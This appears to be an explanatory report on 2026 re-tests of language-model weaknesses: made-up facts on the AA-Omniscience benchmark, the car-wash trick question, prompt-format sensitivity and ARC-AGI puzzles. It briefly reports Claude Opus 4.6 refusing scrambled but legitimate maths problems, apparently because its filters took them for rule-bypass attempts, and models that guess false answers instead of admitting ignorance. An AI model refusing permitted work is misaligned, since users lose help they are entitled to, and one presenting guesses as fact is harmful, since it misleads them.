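The results do not show that models can solve open problems reliably. OpenAI's model produced something worth posting on about 9% of the problems it received, and the 372 include cases of partial progress. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Elaborate prompting does not explain it, since most problems got only one prompt, but outsiders can't test the effects of size, training or settings because OpenAI has not released the model.

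These results also don't settle what the model understands. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The creators of the Winograd schemas had reached a similar view of their own test. Both groups may be right, but the claim that models only recombine known results was a prediction about what models could produce, and it can be false whether or not they understand what they have proved.

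## What re-tests show about factual reliability and unfamiliar tasks

Critics of language models often name four weaknesses that they expect to persist in each new release: models make up facts, react too strongly to the wording of a prompt, fail odd everyday questions, and cannot handle unfamiliar puzzles. The claim about puzzles has mostly stopped being true since 2024. The other three claims still held for at least some models tested in 2026, but the rates differ so much between models and settings that no single figure applies to language models in general.

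### Made-up facts

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In an early measurement, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper reported that GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. The instruction-tuned model did so 21% of the time.

Recalling facts from training is a different task. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark for it called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. A model can answer each question or decline to. Its overall score is in effect

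index = percentage answered correctly − percentage answered falsely

so the index runs from −100 to 100, and declining costs nothing. Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The other 36 gave at least as many false answers as correct ones. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13.

Most benchmarks don't deduct points for wrong answers, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Developers who tune their models for these benchmarks may therefore be teaching them to guess. This index adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so a guess with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only if p is above one half.

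Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of false answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%, it gives false answers to 0.59 × 30%, or about 18%, of all questions. The table applies the same calculation to four models from the autumn of 2026, assuming that each answers 70% correctly so that they can be compared.

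| Model | Hallucination rate | False answers among all questions, if 70% are right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 15% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 1% |

The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

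How often a model gives false answers depends on how much it knows as well as how willing it is to guess. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and gives false answers to 59% of the rest gives false answers to 6% of all questions. For a model that answers 40% correctly and gives false answers to 11% of the rest, the figure is 7%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate of false answers among questions not answered correctly on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining to answer almost every question, but it would then be of little use.

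Claude Fable 5.1 had the opposite problem. It answered 67% of the questions correctly, more than any other model on that list, but scored 43 on the index. The 24-point difference means that it gave false answers to about 24% of all questions, or about 73% of those it did not get right.

The best models have improved mostly by answering more questions correctly, not by admitting ignorance more often. The top index score rose from 13 in November 2025 to 44 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra led. The highest accuracy rose from 57% in Artificial Analysis's April 2026 results to 67% in September. Guessing rates have not fallen steadily. The lowest in April was 17%, for a version of Grok 4.20. Gemini 4 Argon later reached 4%, but its successor, Carbon, guessed more often, and GPT-6.2 Astra, newer than both, guessed far more often.

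Language models therefore still make up facts, but the claim that they cannot tell when they don't know is not true of all of them, since Argon gave a false answer to only one in 25 of the questions it could not answer correctly. These rates are for hard questions and don't show how often a model misleads someone in ordinary use. The closest figure for ordinary use comes from the European Broadcasting Union, which found that AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases, as reported by Voronoi, a data graphics site. That test covered only news and predates all the models in the table.

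### Walking to the car wash

Early in 2026, people began sharing a question that many chatbots got wrong. The user usually writes, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away", and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

IBM describes two common reactions. Sceptics took the answers as proof that AI is not very intelligent, while others blamed the question for leaving out information. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* provides some evidence on the second point. Wunderlich, who wrote it, works with Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Wunderlich had 10,000 people answer the same question by choosing "walk" or "drive", and 71.5% chose "drive". This suggests the question is clear enough for most people, but more than a quarter got it wrong, perhaps because they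 answered in a hurry.

In February, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question, using each developer's default settings. On a single run, 11 models answered correctly. When he asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time, and 33 were wrong every time. Perplexity's Sonar, one of the 11 that passed the single run, gave the absurd argument that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving. In the next ten runs, it used the same argument to recommend walking.

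chorrocks ran a similar test on consumer chat products between March and May, with a car wash 100 feet away and one run per setting. The table combines results from both tests.

| Model | Date (2026) | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | February | Default | 0 of 10 right |
| GPT-5 | February | Default | 7 of 10 right |
| GPT-5.2 | February | Default | 0 of 10 right |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | February | Default | 4 of 10 right |
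| Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 | February | Default | 10 of 10 right |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 | May | Reasoning off, then on | Wrong, then right |
| DeepSeek R1 | April, then May | Reasoning on | Wrong, then right |
| Mistral's chat product | March, then May | Three modes | 2 of 3 right, then 0 of 3 |

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.2 failed every run in February, although GPT-5 had passed most of its runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, passed all ten. GPT-5.2 may have failed because reasoning was off by default, since in May it failed with reasoning off and passed with it on. But GPT-5.4, which told the user that driving 100 feet to a car wash "is how a joke starts", failed with reasoning on and off.

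DeepSeek R1's written reasoning shows how its answer changed. In April the reasoning included the fact that the car had to be at the car wash, but then treated the question as a riddle, and the model answered "walk". In May the reasoning still treated the question as a riddle, but the model kept the right answer. chorrocks credits an update by DeepSeek, though with only one run each time, luck could also explain the change. *The Carwash Test*, the methodology page for these runs, acknowledges that repeated runs of the same system can differ.

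By May the question was also famous, so developers could have trained their models on it. chorrocks raises this possibility for Anthropic's models, which passed in every version he tried with automatic reasoning on. New questions of the same kind are a better test, and two studies used them.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models preferred walking to driving at increasing distances, first to a car wash and then to a coffee shop, where nobody needs a car. If a model understood that the car has to be at the car wash, distance should not affect its answer for that destination. But in all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations. The need to bring the car made every model somewhat more inclined to drive, but did not by itself determine the answer.

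One of the seven, GPT-OSS-120B, chose "drive" in all six wordings of the car wash question, yet its preferences followed the same curve as the others'. It passed because it gave the distance less weight, so a correct answer at 100 metres does not show that a model has understood the problem. The same model got only one run in ten right in Wunderlich's test. The two tests differ in wording, distance and how they record the answer, and any of these could explain the different results.

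Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a much larger test. Each of its 1,145 questions is a request for help with a plan that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and includes numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. A model passes if it points out the problem and declines to work out the plan.

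| Model | Traps avoided |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had answered the famous question correctly in all ten of Wunderlich's runs, but it avoided fewer than half of the traps in this wider family of questions. The next versions from Anthropic and OpenAI both did better than their predecessors, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than the older R1.

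These percentages overstate the weakness. Wu and colleagues gave candidate questions to a strong reasoning model, kept the ones it got wrong, and rewrote the ones it got right to make the trap harder to spot. They say the test is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

They also found that the models usually had the knowledge they needed. Most of the models that failed could explain the obstacle when asked about it without the surrounding task, and adding a short instruction removed much of the problem. Some models noticed the obstacle and carried on anyway, which GLM-5.1 did in 86.2% of the cases where it recognised the obstacle. These results fit a failure to apply knowledge of everyday life better than a lack of common sense.

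Three leading models passed every run of the car wash question in February, so the claim that leading models fail it was already too broad. The more general claim about hidden obstacles still held in July for all 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested. No results on either test were found for the models of autumn 2026.

### Wording and format

The best-known study of prompt format is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024) by Melanie Sclar and colleagues. They varied details that don't affect a prompt's meaning, such as spacing, capitalization and punctuation. On one task, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats.

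No rerun of that test on a 2026 frontier model has turned up. The closest recent evidence comes from *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which made much harsher changes. It disguised the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 14 ways, such as reversing every word or mixing in the letters of another problem. Each prompt explained how to recover the original, so a careful person with pen and paper could do this.

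| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B (open weights) | 47% |
| Nemotron-7B (open weights) | 55% |

Claude's large drop is mostly due to refusals. It declined most of the prompts with scrambled symbols, and Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook them for attempts to bypass its rules. The scores alone would have suggested that Claude could not do the mathematics.

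The layout still mattered for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, which scored 98% when the text ran back and forth across a grid and 65% when it ran up and down. Simple word substitutions caused much less trouble for all the models. People don't normally send chatbots text arranged in grids, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary rewording, except that a model able to decode such text is unlikely to be confused by a missing space.

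Golikov and colleagues also gave models several normal problems in one prompt and graded only the last. Claude Opus 4.6 and every open model did worse on that problem than when they got it alone, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up well. Earlier material in a prompt can evidently affect how well a model answers the same question.

The car wash question gives the clearest example of this with normal text. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. Four of them were:

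| Text added before the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Details about the user, including where the car was parked | 30% |
| An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result | 85% |
| Everything combined | 100% |

The instruction helped more than the facts about the car, probably because it made the model state the goal before recommending anything. But it was much less effective inside longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up study, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 100 of 100 trials with the instruction alone. When the instruction was part of two longer prompts of the kind that companies use in products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

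Prompt sensitivity therefore still existed in early 2026, and on this question it could reduce a perfect score to zero. It seems to be much weaker for the best models on mathematics, even when the text is badly scrambled. It is unknown whether a change in spacing can still move a frontier model's score by dozens of points, but this would be easy to test.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and games

François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. The second version uses harder puzzles in the same format. The third replaces the grids with simple games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs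 all three.

| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 2024: 5% | Claude Opus 5, summer 2026: 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025: 37.6% | Claude Opus 5, summer 2026: 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Every frontier model at launch, March 2026: below 1% | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: 70.3% or 100%, depending on the set-up |

The score for GPT-4o comes from the foundation's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The score for Opus 4.5 comes from ARC Prize's review of 2025, published nine months after the second version came out. The Decoder reported the scores of Claude Opus 5. For the third version, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives the launch scores, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest ones.

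Leaked puzzles could explain some of the rise on the second version, but not all of it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that the foundation has sent its "semi-private" puzzles to companies' servers to test their models. But the foundation also runs a contest in which programs work offline on fully private puzzles, and the winning score there rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal.

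On the third version, the result depends on what information the model can retain between moves. In the standard set-up, it can retain only the notes it writes. The other set-up, the "provider adapter", uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations.

| Model | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
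| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | no score found |

People disagree about which score counts. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the adapter is proprietary software that OpenAI's rivals cannot use. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can switch on. On that view the adapter is fair, because a customer would use the model with those features. The standard set-up is still better for comparing developers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* announces that the foundation will publish both scores.

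The models of March 2026 might also have scored higher on the games at launch with their memory intact, and running them again with an adapter would show by how much. The set-up cannot explain all of the improvement, though, because the best standard score also rose, from below 1% when ARC Prize (2026) launched the games on 25 March to 62.7% when GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September.

ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished the level. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline leaves out people who gave up, which if anything makes it harder to beat.

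The claim that models cannot solve ARC puzzles no longer holds for the first two versions. It also no longer holds for the third when models use the adapter, but their success rate is much lower without it. These results don't show that models can cope with every unfamiliar situation because, as ARC Prize points out, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

### Moving goalposts or a persistent weakness

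In a March 2026 article about the third ARC test, on which every frontier model had scored below 1%, The Decoder described the first two as effectively saturated. Some critics see such a sequence as the same weakness reappearing. They say developers train models to pass each test, and models then fail the next one because they still lack the general ability. Defenders reply that critics abandon each test once models pass it and move on to whatever is still unsolved. Marcus and Alexander had the same argument over GPT-3.

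The sequence of scores fits both accounts, so it cannot settle which is right. Designers release a new test when current models fail it, so its first scores will be low even if the remaining weaknesses are few and shrinking. Developers then work on the published test, so its scores will rise even if nothing else improves. Replacing a test is not dishonest. ARC Prize describes its series as a search for the remaining gap between AI and people, and said when it launched the third version that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

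Predictions made in advance are more informative. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that models would still need more actions than people, even in games they could solve. GPT-6 Astra proved this wrong within six months, which is good evidence against one specific version of the "persistent weakness" account. A prediction that skill at the grid puzzles would carry over immediately to the games would also have been wrong, because in March models that had mastered the puzzles failed almost completely at the games.

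Following old findings across many models avoids the problem of selecting only weaknesses that are still unsolved. Queen and Zou's re-test of 50 well-known findings is the best example so far. Most of the effects had weakened or disappeared, which suggests that weaknesses don't generally persist from one generation of models to the next, although some clearly do. However, well-known findings may fade faster than obscure ones because developers know about them.

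Following old findings cannot reveal new kinds of failure, so someone also has to look for those in the same way in every model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a program that could do this. It starts from the questions in an existing benchmark, has a language model write new ones, and uses web searches and code to check the answers. It decides where to look next with the score

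failure rate so far + β × √(ln N ÷ n)

where n is the number of times it has explored a question, N is the number for the question that led to it, and β sets how much the program favours neglected areas. The program therefore returns to topics where the model often fails, without ignoring the rest.

Starting from MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the search found error rates of 86% for Llama 3.1 8B, 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 65% for GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. For two models from 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 47% and 38%. The search still found many failures in the newer models, but fewer than in the older ones. This is only weak evidence of progress, because the five models differ in size and come from five developers.

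A better study would run the same search on successive models from one developer, then test each model on every failure found in the others. As with Marcus's prompts, real progress would show in new failures becoming harder to find, not just in newer models getting the old ones right.

Even that would not show how much the failures matter to users. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the model's perfect score and users' complaints about its failures, and both can be accurate. The complaints show that failures happen, but not how often. Neither Wu and colleagues nor ARC Prize drew their tasks from what people normally ask models to do.

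A random sample of real requests would give the missing failure rate. If that rate were about 1%, a sample of roughly 1,500 requests would measure it to within half a percentage point. Researchers would need users' permission, people to judge the answers, and the same procedure for each new model. Companies that run chatbots are in the best position to do this, but no published series of this kind has been found.

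ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of its benchmark early in 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether models can come up with new ideas. Its first scores will probably be low, since the designers are targeting what current models cannot do. They could make those scores more informative by also testing models from 2024 and 2025, and by stating beforehand what result would convince them that the gap had closed.
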